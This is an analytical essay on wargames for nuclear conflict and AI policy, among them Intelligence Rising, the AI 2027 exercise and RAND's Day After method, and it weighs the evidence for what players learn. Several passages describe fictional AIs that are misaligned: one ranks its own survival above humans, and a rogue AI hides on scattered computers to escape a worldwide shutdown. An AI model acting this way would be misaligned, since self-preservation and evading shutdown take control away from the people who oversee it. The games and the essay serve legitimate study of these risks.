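In 2019 a RAND group criticised the SIGNAL team's plans in *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, a letter to the journal *Science*. The group argued that only experts in geopolitics could show how people behave in an international conflict, according to Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*. Reddie said they might be right, but called their claim "a testable theory" and said they had no data to support it.

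SIGNAL's data partly test whether expertise affects play. Games with more players who had worked in national security, or who said they knew about nuclear issues, involved nuclear use about as often as other games. Reddie and Goldblum conclude that expertise made little difference. However, each additional player with national security experience raised the odds that someone would use a high-yield weapon by about 40 per cent. This result was statistically significant, but the researchers tested so many characteristics that it could be a fluke.

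The players who reported national security experience were not necessarily senior. A junior analyst could report such experience and still know little about how a president decides. The American officials in the Cold War games used nuclear weapons far less often than SIGNAL's players, but they also played by different rules and in front of colleagues. To find out how much expertise matters, researchers would need to test senior officials and ordinary players in the same game under the same conditions.

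The project made a board game for knowledgeable players and a tabletop exercise for senior ones. Because the two groups played different versions, any difference in how they played could come from either the players or the version. Reddie and Goldblum published their results before that comparison had been made. Using language models as players would produce many more games, but War on the Rocks argues that such games reveal little about how humans would handle a nuclear conflict.

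### What SIGNAL can offer a teacher

Goldblum and Reddie designed SIGNAL for analysis rather than teaching. They note that teachers can use a game to measure performance before and after a course if there is a right way to play. The SIGNAL surveys asked about age, education, politics, work and knowledge of national security, but did not measure performance in this way. Reddie said in Route Fifty's *Can data-rich war games improve decisions?* (2019) that the game included no psychometric or similar tests. No published study appears to have measured learning among SIGNAL players.

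SIGNAL gives good reason to doubt that learning from experience makes war games "inherently educational", as Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* claims. The researchers can trace every card a player laid and every message they sent, but they don't know whether that player understood deterrence any better afterwards. A player who launched a nuclear attack on Purple in the third round and won may have learned mainly that nuclear weapons always work and cost about the same as an invasion.

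Some of the features that make the online game's data reliable are unhelpful in a classroom. Strangers type to each other against a clock, with no facilitator and no debrief. Letchford and colleagues say that a game took four hours on the board, including the instructions, and one hour online. A teacher would probably prefer the board game because players had no strict time limits and could argue across the table. Researchers would probably prefer the online version because they sometimes missed what board players said.

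Players online offered one another nuclear protection, proposed agreements not to use nuclear weapons first, and broke alliances. But the rules limited what they could do about any of this, and they couldn't persuade an umpire to accept a new idea, such as an inspection agreement that the software would enforce.

The automatic record could improve a debrief. An instructor could print the messages Green and Purple sent before the first strike and ask each student what they had thought the other was planning. The class could also play both versions, then discuss why their handful of games can't show whether tailored weapons matter.

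The Sandia team later used SIGNAL's technology for ASSENT, a game in which NATO staff practise reaching decisions by consensus in a crisis. ASSENT is closer to a rehearsal than to an experiment. New staff can play short sessions from different locations to become familiar with the alliance's procedures. Reinhardt and colleagues describe how the game works but do not report testing whether staff follow the procedures better after playing.

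Such a test would be easy to add to an online game. The software could randomly give half the players a short quiz on deterrence before the game and the other half the same quiz afterward. Each player would take the quiz only once, so practice could not explain a higher score in the second group. A higher score would probably mean the game had taught them something, as long as the researchers also counted the people who quit halfway.

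## Intelligence Rising, a role-play of the race to advanced AI

In Intelligence Rising, a facilitator settles most moves by judgement, whereas SIGNAL's software settled every move by fixed rules. Small teams play governments and technology companies through an imagined decade, usually in about four hours. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed the game for people who make decisions about AI or soon will. They have written at length about what they saw players do, but much less about what the players learned.

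### From free play to a rulebook

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), tried out an AI scenario with two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's page on the game, *Intelligence Rising*.

For the next two years the game had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles, from heads of government and company executives to campaigners and United Nations officials, and could attempt anything they had time for. Avin and colleagues asked them to be realistic but not too cautious. About one in ten of a player's actions was supposed to be something they thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening in reality. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with 17.1 per cent unemployment, a universal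 basic income and China about to found a small city on Mars. By then, newspapers in the game were also reporting that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

The designers wanted to be able to compare sessions, so in late summer 2019 they spent five days writing a structured version. It had eight roles: a president and a defence chief each for the United States and China, and a chief executive and a head of AI research each for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Tencent, a Chinese technology firm. They also drew up a technology tree, a chart showing which AI advances depend on earlier ones. The tree soon offered more options than players could handle, and some chose at random or took the first one that looked good enough.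 Avin and colleagues thought this might be a real problem as well as a fault in the game, since actual decision-makers could also face more new technologies than they can assess.

The designers cut the tree down to two lanes for the online version, which they began testing in April 2020. One lane covers AI that works with language and models the world, and the other AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Both lanes have four levels, and the highest leads to either AGI or "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a collection of specialised systems that together can do the same range of work. Either counts as transformative AI, which the designers expect to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

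Games in person resumed in 2022. In 2023 the designers added a second tree, of policies for governing AI, and by 2025 teams could play newer companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now runs the game. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Technology Strategy Roleplay* shows its income growing from about £232,000 to £306,500 in the year to April 2025. The charity also has a newer game about AI in scientific research, Science 2030, which it presented with Google DeepMind and a British government research agency at a session called SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge*. (A 2026 documentary, listed as SXSW London's *Intelligence Rising* (2026), has the same name but follows a war game designed by the AI entrepreneur Marc Warner.)

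### How a team wins

Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, as well as points of "AI talent", which represent researchers and, in later games, data and computing power. A turn represents two years. In each turn, a team assigns its talent to research or products and takes two policy actions, which can be anything the players can describe. The designers wanted attention to be scarce, so a government gets only eight to twelve actions over a game of four to six turns to deal with all of AI's effects on the world.

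*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slide deck that introduces the rules to players, gives two ways to win. A team wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops either technology without sufficient safety measures.

No team wins by keeping the world stable. A government that spends ten years preventing disasters helps everyone avoid losing, but it meets neither of the conditions for winning. This helps players understand why a government might neglect a danger it understands. It also gives them a reason to race from the start, whatever they think of AI.

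### One turn, with the dice

Suppose the third turn begins with Alphabet ahead in AI and China ahead in cyber power. The American team uses one action to propose international inspections of AI laboratories and the other to give more visas to foreign researchers. Alphabet publicly welcomes inspections but secretly puts three points of talent into reaching the next level of the language lane, which the inspections would probably forbid. China publicly offers to discuss the proposal and secretly tries to break into Alphabet's network to copy its research. Tencent recruits students through its video games. At least one of a team's two actions has to be public, but all the teams choose their actions before they learn what the others have done.

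The facilitator then resolves everything at once with six-sided dice, counting a five or a six as a success. In the 2020 rules a team rolled one die for each point of talent it had put into a project, so Alphabet would roll three. If one success is enough, Alphabet has a 70 per cent chance, because all three dice fail about 30 per cent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). The chance would be 42 per cent if only a six counted, and 26 per cent if fives and sixes counted but Alphabet needed two of them. The players' slides don't include the number of successes an action needs, and a facilitator can change the odds more by deciding that something is difficult than a team does by moving a point or two of talent.

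Suppose both Alphabet and China succeed. The facilitator tells China privately that it has the research and tells Alphabet nothing. Alphabet's new level of technology unlocks products that add to its budget. It also creates what the game calls a concern, such as widespread job losses. Global stability, which starts the game at seven out of ten, drops by a point. The American team wants to respond but has used both its actions, so it must wait two years to address the job losses.

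Near the end, one or more teams usually get close to transformative AI. The facilitator asks a team that is about to deploy it whether it would rather wait. If the team goes ahead, another roll determines whether the system is safe. When several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone.

### Forty-three games and three memories

The fullest account of play is a 2025 paper in *Futures* by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Seven were for university courses, seven for think tanks or other non-profits, six for student groups and six for training courses outside universities. Four were for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurance companies and three for other kinds of client. The remaining five took place at conferences. Most games had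 8 to 12 players, but the conference games had 20 to 60.

The players were unrepresentative of the public and of governments. In at least ten games, more than half of them worked in AI development or AI governance, and in another fifteen, more than half were training to do so. All five conferences were part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a leading threat to humanity. These players probably understood the technology tree better than most officials would. Many had also accepted the game's main message before playing.

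The paper is based on the recollections of three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. After each game they were supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and rating how strongly eleven themes, such as espionage or agreements between states, had featured, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, a facilitator had also written a report for the client. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own sessions to refresh their memories. Each then listed answers to three questions: what policymakers should know, what kept happening in play, and how running the game had changed their own views. Finally, Saeri led a session in which the three sorted their answers into groups on a virtual board.

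This procedure is better than asking three people to write down whatever comes to mind, because each had to answer alone before hearing the others. But they had been sharing lessons for years, so their answers were not really independent. For the 26 games without a form, words such as "often" and "usually" are based mainly on memory, and people remember a nuclear exchange more easily than a dull negotiation. The researchers could have used the 17 forms to report how strongly each theme featured in those games, but the paper doesn't give these figures.

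The facilitators also designed the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. Clients paid for 22 of the games, and the facilitators received a fixed fee for these, though they often waived it. They disclose all this and warn that they may have steered the stories, both openly and without meaning to.

### What kept happening

Espionage was one of the most common events in the games. Governments, and less often companies, broke into rivals' networks to steal research or the weights of a trained model, the numbers that make it work. Because the thefts were secret, a team could spend the whole game building a lead and learn only in the last turn that another team had matched it. Deception was equally common. In the paper's example, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret.

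Teams tended to form national blocs. Players on the Chinese government and company teams would sit at one table and plan their turns together, though the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. American companies also worked with their government, but they wanted favours in return and hid more from it. In quite a few games, a company agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources.

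Conflict usually came late in the game. A state or bloc that saw its rival about to complete transformative AI had a strong reason to attack, generally through cyberattacks and sometimes with military force. A few games involved nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. The invasion slowed the American companies but did not stop them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that military conflict never improved the outcome of a game, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and made everybody hurry.

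Players agreed to slow down or to build transformative AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one party usually broke the agreement. Deals that teams rushed to make at the end seldom satisfied both governments. Games ended better when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on ways to verify what everyone was doing.

In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Companies in particular spent a lot of time telling governments how much it mattered, then cut corners near the end. No team in any game delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator nearly always offered that option.

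That last observation is striking because so many of these players cared about AI safety in real life. It may show how strongly a race can distort people's judgement. Another, simpler explanation is that the players had been at it for hours and the game was about to end, so a team that waited would give up its chance to win and had no later rounds to protect. SIGNAL's players were in a similar position in their last round. In Intelligence Rising, some teams did agree to pause AI development earlier, before anybody had reached AGI or CAIS, and according to the facilitators this often prevented a catastrophe. A debrief could ask players why they were sometimes willing to stop at that stage but not once they had a finished system.

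### Patterns that the rules help to produce

Several of the recurring patterns follow quite directly from how the game works.

| What facilitators often saw | What in the game encourages it |
|---|---|
| States build up military and cyber power | A lasting three-point lead in either wins the game |
| Governments deal with problems late | Companies keep creating new concerns, while a government has two actions every two years |
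| American elections upset agreements | Dice decide an American election every two turns |
| China takes over its AI companies more easily than the United States does | American attempts have to pass extra checks, for opposition in Congress or in court |
| Parties to a treaty break it | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it wants to defect |

These rules are all reasonable. Congress might well resist a government takeover of Microsoft, and players would learn nothing about treaties from one that nobody could break. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The fact that governments fall behind in most games therefore mainly confirms that the design works. Yet they recommend that real governments prepare for possible nationalisation, based partly on what happened in play.

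Players' behaviour is more informative when the rules did not require it. Nobody told the two Chinese teams to sit together, so their doing so shows that the players thought of a Chinese company as an arm of the state, whether or not that view is accurate.

### Who plays China

Of the 35 games with a recorded location, 34 were for groups in Europe or the United States and one was for a student group in Singapore. Most people who played the Chinese government were therefore outsiders guessing how it would behave. The facilitators noticed that players were much more comfortable in Western roles, but doubted that this meant they played those roles accurately, since even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

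These doubts ought to apply to the paper's conclusions about China too, but they are less evident there. The facilitators report that in the game, China acted fairly rationally and consistently to reduce the risk of catastrophe, was usually more responsible and predictable than the United States, and took AI safety at least as seriously. They say years of running the game have made them more accepting of the idea that China might "win" an AI race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states.

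The behavior of Western players acting as China is not a good argument for that position, though there may be others. A player who has worried about AI safety for years may play China's leaders as if they shared that worry. In RAND's political game in the 1950s, by contrast, specialists played the Soviet government. The rules could also contribute to the result, because the American team faces an election every two turns and the paper describes no comparable upheaval for China.

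Running the game also made the facilitators more worried about a direct military conflict over AI, and they came to think that changing the incentives of governments and companies matters more than giving them information. Running dozens of sessions is a good way to think hard about a subject, but these are three people's reactions to stories they helped write. Players who came for one afternoon may have taken away something quite different.

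To reduce this problem, students who play China could read Chinese policy documents first, or a China specialist could sit with the facilitator and object when a move seems wrong. Without such help, the facilitator should at least make clear in the debrief that China's moves reflected the class's own assumptions about the country.

### A deliberately fast clock

When the designers built the structured game in 2019, they also set the pace of AI progress above their own median estimates, so that players would come away thinking that progress might be quicker than they had assumed. The faster pace was practical too, because players cannot role-play the politics of 2100 but can still use the governments and alliances they know if transformative AI arrives within ten or fifteen years.

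In 2020, Avin and colleagues gave further reasons for the choice. They argued that role-play works best with large and uncertain changes, that a dramatic timeline keeps people engaged, and that decision-makers needed to start preparing if such changes were only decades away. They acknowledged that experts disagreed about how soon advanced AI would come, and said they pointed out the bias in every debrief.

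AI progress then sped up, and in 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues found "to our chagrin" that the exaggerated pace had been more accurate than their own estimates. They also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which both AI experts and professional forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests by 2024 or 2025.

Events did bear out the faster pace, and someone who shortened their timeline after playing in 2020 was better prepared for ChatGPT. But the game would have shortened that player's timeline just as much if AI had stalled, because the designers had chosen the pace for its effect. Players could not have learned from the dice how fast AI would really advance. The evidence behind a fast forecast could have given them a good reason to change their minds, and a debrief or a short reading can supply that evidence.

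The designers were less accurate about who would lead the race. They chose Microsoft as one of the American companies because of its 2019 investment in OpenAI, and they admit that the game concentrated on big firms while small start-ups were producing many of the best systems. Computing power became so important in play that they wrote new rules for it at a participant's request.

The speed of AI progress in the game also affects what players conclude about governments. A government gets two actions every two years however quickly the technology advances, so faster progress gives it more problems per action. The same players might look quite competent if AI advanced at half the speed. The designers could test this by running some sessions with slower progress and changing nothing else, just as SIGNAL's designers varied only the nuclear weapons, but they do not report having tried it.

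Telling players about the bias afterwards is honest, and more than many designers do. But by then players have spent four hours watching AI overtake their plans, and a caveat is easier to forget than that experience. A facilitator could disclose the bias at the start, or ask players to write down their own timelines before the game and explain in the debrief why they had or hadn't changed them.

The game is openly meant, in part, to persuade. CSER lists making transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" as its first function. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted members of the Trump administration to play because it would be great to help them realise that AI development needs some coordination. Many people who study AI would agree with him. But an official who suspects that the game exists to promote that conclusion has a reason to discount it, and the rules do penalise players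 who don't coordinate.

### What players may have learned

According to its *Trustees' Report* (2024), Technology Strategy Roleplay hopes to help decision-makers develop the skills they need to steer AI towards the public good. This aim goes beyond raising awareness, since it involves learning and perhaps changes in behaviour.

The facilitators believe the game can change people's minds a great deal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that following a concrete path from the present to a very different future made dramatic change easier to imagine and let players discuss ideas that might sound too speculative at work. Players learned some humility about planning when other teams wrecked their strategies. They also came to see how much cybersecurity and computing power matter, and playing an unfamiliar role gave them more sympathy for the pressures on people who hold it in real life.

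All of this is plausible, especially the point about plans going wrong, because players experience it directly and it holds however fast AI develops. But the paper doesn't report how many players changed their minds, about what, or for how long. It cautions that these are "facilitator impressions" from talking to players during and just after games.

In the first couple of turns, players mostly worried about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later they turned to catastrophic risks. The facilitators take this as a sign that the game broadens people's view of the dangers, but the technology tree only produces potentially catastrophic AI in the later turns, so players would shift their attention this way even if their opinions hadn't changed. The facilitators would have to ask players about their real-world worries before and after the game to find out whether their views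 had changed.

Players also often resisted the idea that a single company could grow rich enough to take control of the future. The paper lists this resistance among players' misconceptions and compares such a company to the East India Company in the 1700s, though it grants that the players may have had a realistic view of markets. Nobody knows which side is right. Players who drop the objection by the end of the session may have learned something, or they may have got tired of arguing with the person running the game.

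The designers planned to measure all this properly. CSER says they survey participants before and after play, and that a series of academic papers based on the surveys and on observation "will be published shortly". In their 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues attributed the forthcoming evaluation to Mani and colleagues. In the journal version, they leave out the name and promise a separate study based on surveys and interviews "in due course".

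That study did not appear to have been published by December 2026. The delay is not evidence of bad results, since academic projects often stall for lack of time or money. Lara Mani also helped design the game, so her evaluation would not be fully independent, but it would still be far more useful than impressions. Interviews could help identify the moments that changed players' minds, and the surveys could show how many players changed their minds and in which direction.

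For now, the published evidence on players is mostly about how much they seemed to enjoy the game and what the people running it thought they had learned. The paper also doesn't report whether any of the AI companies that arranged a game later changed what they did. It would be worth asking them, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider the companies in the game more irresponsible than either government.

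## The AI 2027 exercise and a university megagame

In Intelligence Rising, the timing of each AI advance depends on dice rolls and the teams' investments. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, runs a tabletop exercise in which AI improves on a schedule the organisers set beforehand. Players decide how governments, companies and the AI itself respond. This is also a war game in NATO's sense, because the players' choices change what happens next.

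The schedule comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, summarised the plot in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with Filan (2026). A fictional American company called OpenBrain is close to automating coding in early 2027 when China steals its model. AI then takes over more and more of the research that improves AI. By the end of the year it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, which the writers call superintelligence. Staff find signs that the AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down for a few months, switch to a safer design, and keep control.

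### How a session runs

A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Play starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when the American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China is running a stolen copy. The organisers start there because it is the last point in their story that they feel is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think governments are unlikely to intervene much before then, and that no company is likely to be secure enough to keep China out. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves, and the players decide what happens.

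The roles include the American president, China, the head of the leading AI company and the AI. Each half-hour round represents a few months. Players choose what their characters do, and a facilitator from the project guides the story. Most sessions end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power. Every session has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have included a third world war.

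The organisers have run the exercise more than 30 times, for players including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. That count is probably out of date, because it comes from a page that still lists *AI 2027* as the group's first major release, and another scenario followed in July 2026. The organisers do not give a total number of players, but 30 sessions of 8 to 14 players would fill 240 to 420 seats.

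### Playing the AI

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes an afternoon he spent playing the AI in a tabletop exercise. A dozen people sat around a conference table, with the players representing the president and the chief of staff opposite him. The man on his left played the entire AI safety community. Adler first rolled dice to determine his character's values. The resulting AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humans if it had to choose.

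That roll settled one of the afternoon's most important questions before anyone had made a decision. The organisers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, and dice are a reasonable way to represent that. But dice also limit what the sessions can reveal. The organisers report that the AI is sometimes misaligned and sometimes not, but if dice decide its starting values, how often it is misaligned depends largely on the odds the organisers chose.

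A human also has to play an AI that soon becomes smarter than any human, and Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be. The facilitator can limit the AI to what its player thinks of, which makes it too weak, or let it succeed in ways nobody has explained, which makes the result depend on how powerful the facilitator believes such an AI would be. Adler says the role gave him an interesting view of trying to succeed as a misaligned AI. Playing it could teach him something about that character's incentives, but not whether real AI systems will have such goals.

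The blog post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes another player's session in Washington. The AI went rogue so openly that the players agreed to shut it down worldwide and unplugged the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players also found they had switched off every other AI that might have helped fight it.

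The players lost because, when they discussed their position at the end, they largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably find some way to outmanoeuvre everybody. The AI had taken no further action against them. Players with different beliefs about what a superintelligence can do from a few stolen computers might have called the same position a win. The blogger also asks whether beating a rogue AI would mean handing power to other AI systems, and argues for continuing restraint in making AI more powerful.

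A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* had played both the AI Futures Project's game, which took their group more than six hours, and another AI game that took an hour and a half, and thought they had "maybe learned approximately as much" from the short one. In both, they wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt limited by the game master's quick, ad hoc decisions. This is one person's impression, but it matches a familiar complaint about free adjudication. It is also hard to check, because the organisers' public description doesn't explain how the facilitator decides what works, and people have asked online for the rules.

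### Writing the scenario and teaching it

The organisers use the exercise to improve their own forecasts as well as to teach. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that about 25 sessions informed *AI 2027*, along with feedback from more than 100 people. (The project's own page credits "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of people.)

Lifland told Filan that a writer who always picks the most likely next step ends up with a story too calm to be likely as a whole. If a shocking event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month, that writer will never include it, yet it has a 52 per cent chance of happening at least once in two years (1 − 0.97²⁴). Games can help because people playing rival governments surprise one another, which gives a writer surprises to choose from. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should probably have had more surprises.

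However, using one game for both purposes makes the results circular. Early sessions helped shape the scenario, which now sets the opening position and pace of later sessions. If new players tend to act like the governments in *AI 2027*, this adds little support for the scenario, because earlier players helped shape how those governments behave and many new players will have read the scenario.

The organisers say that many participants have found the exercise helpful for thinking about how AGI might go. This is evidence of how participants reacted, but the organisers do not appear to have tested players before and after to measure what they learned.

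### A pace the players cannot test

A bigger problem is that the organisers set the pace of AI progress before the session. Players can get some idea of what institutions might do if AI improved as fast as in *AI 2027*, but they can't learn from playing whether AI will improve that fast.

Suppose a congressional staffer leaves the game thinking that governments have an 80 per cent chance of losing control of AI if it advances as fast as it did in the game, and a 30 per cent chance if it advances more slowly. If she thinks the fast pace is 20 per cent likely, her overall estimate should be 40 per cent (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3). The game informed only the 80 per cent figure. If she tells her employer that loss of control is 80 per cent likely, she is treating the fast pace, which the game assumed, as something it found.

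Even the 80 per cent figure depends on how fast AI improves in the game. If it had improved at half the speed, the players would have faced a weaker opponent after the few months that the shutdown took in Washington.

The fast technology tree in Intelligence Rising raises the same problem. *Beyond human control* (2025), an article on the game, notes that its creators' belief in fast and dangerous AI is "baked into the game's rules".

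#### The case for a fixed schedule

The organisers have good reasons for committing to dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. Working through a whole story in detail makes them notice questions and connections they had missed, and lets other people check years later who was right. They call their task impossible, like predicting a third world war, but still worth attempting, just as the American military plays out conflicts over Taiwan. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario about an international deal to delay superintelligence, adds that many policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed, and that a concrete story needs a concrete timeline.

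Urgency is another reason to rehearse a fast scenario. Lifland told Filan that slower progress is plausible but feels less pressing because people can deal with it later. Similarly, a school fire drill prepares people for the fire that leaves the least time to get out, even though nobody claims that the building will burn down this year.

However, a good scenario can make its dates feel likely, whereas a fire drill doesn't make pupils think that fires are common. Lifland hoped *AI 2027* would feel more "pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and he was glad that many readers came to think AI could advance quickly. He was less happy that some fixed on 2027. Acting out those dates for four hours could well have a stronger effect than reading about them.

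The team also chose 2027 partly for convenience. When they started writing, it was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but Lifland says that shifting the story by a year or two, or halving its speed, would have been a lot of work. The team still regarded 2027 as the single most likely year, which is consistent with a later median because their forecasts gave some weight to dates many years away.

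#### How the forecasts have moved

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, defining AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
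| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both medians moved later in the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. But the scenario has held up better than this might suggest. In their August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that real progress was running at about 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and their timelines had become slightly shorter. At 75 per cent of that pace, they calculate, AI would reach the "automated coder" stage in mid-2027, when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Their forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down,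 so the new dates are not directly comparable with January's.

The reasons they give for changing their minds include benchmark scores, errors that critics found in their forecasting model, and conversations with other researchers. They don't cite the results of any tabletop exercise, which is sensible, and players could follow their example. If AI does reach these milestones almost on schedule, that will be evidence for the trends and models behind the forecast but not for the exercise, because the sessions would have used the same dates either way.

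The organisers may be able to measure how much the game's schedule affects players' forecasts. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* (2025), they looked for a developer to build a version that millions of people could eventually play, possibly with language models as the other characters. They could give half the players the *AI 2027* schedule and the other half one that runs at half the speed, and ask everyone before and after the game when they expect AGI. If the players on the faster schedule shortened their timelines more, the game's assumed schedule would be influencing their forecasts.

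### Age of Intelligence

In Age of Intelligence, a megagame at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, an AI application appears only once a team has found the money, data and energy to develop it, rather than on such a schedule. Megagames combine role-play with elements of a board game and have several teams, sometimes with hundreds of people, playing at once.

Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Age of Intelligence* describes a three-hour game on 3 December 2024 with thirty students, faculty and staff. Five teams represented major powers and technology companies. An environmental activist pressed them to develop AI sustainably, and an investigative journalist looked for questionable deals. At one point the game master announced that a cyberattack had grounded all air traffic, so the teams could no longer send representatives across the room.

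*Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*, by Palha, Bouwer and colleagues, explains that each player got a sealed sheet of secret goals and that there were no conditions for winning. In the paper's example, a country with an ageing population asks a company for a system that monitors patients at home. The company already has one of the two technologies it needs and invests money, data and energy in developing the other. It then has to explain how it will protect patients' data and deal with wrong readings to a facilitator, who judges the plan and rolls dice. If a check on personal data is announced later, a careless design could hurt the company.

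In interviews, players kept using the word "chaos", which the organisers consider part of a megagame's value. One player remarked how easy it was to let morals slide when pursuing material goals, which is a useful thing to learn about oneself in an ethics course. Others got less out of the freedom. One said that being able to do anything sometimes left them stuck.

Palha and colleagues asked 28 participants how much they had learned about AI and ethics. None said a lot, eleven said something, ten said a little and seven said nothing. Participants could also say on the questionnaire that they had already known something, which few organisers of such games think to ask about.

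| "After participating in the megagame, I can…" | Agree | Disagree | Already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| describe an ethical issue related to the environment | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| describe an ethical issue related to privacy or data governance | 36% | 7% | 57% |
| describe an ethical issue related to accountability | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| explain and justify ways to reduce the ethical risks | 21% | 46% | 32% |

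Excluding those who already knew, 11 of 13 people said they could now describe an environmental issue, but only 6 of 19 said they could explain how to reduce the risks. The activist may account for some of the difference, since that person argued about the environment during the game. Finding good solutions is also harder, and an afternoon of negotiating under time pressure may be a poor way to learn how. These results are people's opinions of their own learning, and some of the 28 were facilitators, whose experience differed from the players'.

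Only six of the 28 respondents said they would use a megagame in their own teaching or work. Sixteen had doubts, mostly about the time, the effort and the difficulty of adapting it, and one thought the return was "a bit low". Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Evaluation MEGA project* nevertheless concludes that the format has "a lot of potential for transforming education". The organisers' own questionnaire supports a more modest claim, that the afternoon was enjoyable and taught most people a little about a subject many of them already knew.

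## RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises for officials

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises require much less of players than the AI 2027 exercise. A session lasts two hours, has two turns and needs no preparation. Nobody plays the AI or a rival government. Ten to sixteen people, usually acting as senior American officials, have to advise the president during a sudden crisis involving advanced AI. RAND uses the sessions to find out what a government would need to know and have ready in such a crisis, and also presents them as a way to prepare the players.

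### The Day After method

RAND developed the method soon after the Soviet Union broke up, for a study of how the spread of nuclear weapons could affect American strategy. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes a three-step exercise. Teams of six to twelve people began on "the day of" a change in the nuclear balance, then moved to "the day after" somebody used a nuclear weapon. Then they went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and asked which policies would make such a crisis less likely or less damaging. At each step, the team wrote a decision memo to the president.

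The study had four scenarios, and 239 people played at least one of them. Millot and colleagues had considered a questionnaire instead, but thought the answers would depend too much on how they worded the questions. They also rejected a game with two opposing teams, the format of RAND's best-known Cold War games. Two-sided games might have developed so differently that nobody could compare the players' strategies, and running them would have kept the researchers too busy to watch. They claimed to have found the main schools of thought in Washington, but did not claim that their findings had any statistical relevance. They published the materials in a separate volume for educators and students.

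In 1995 RAND applied the method to cyberattacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes the scenario, in which a conflict with Iran in the Persian Gulf spreads to computer systems in the United States. More than 170 people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities took part. The designers considered three other scenarios, including a Chinese military operation after Taiwan declares independence. They wanted one they could use for analysis and as "a teaching tool", and they chose the Gulf largely because senior players knew the region and would find the story credible.

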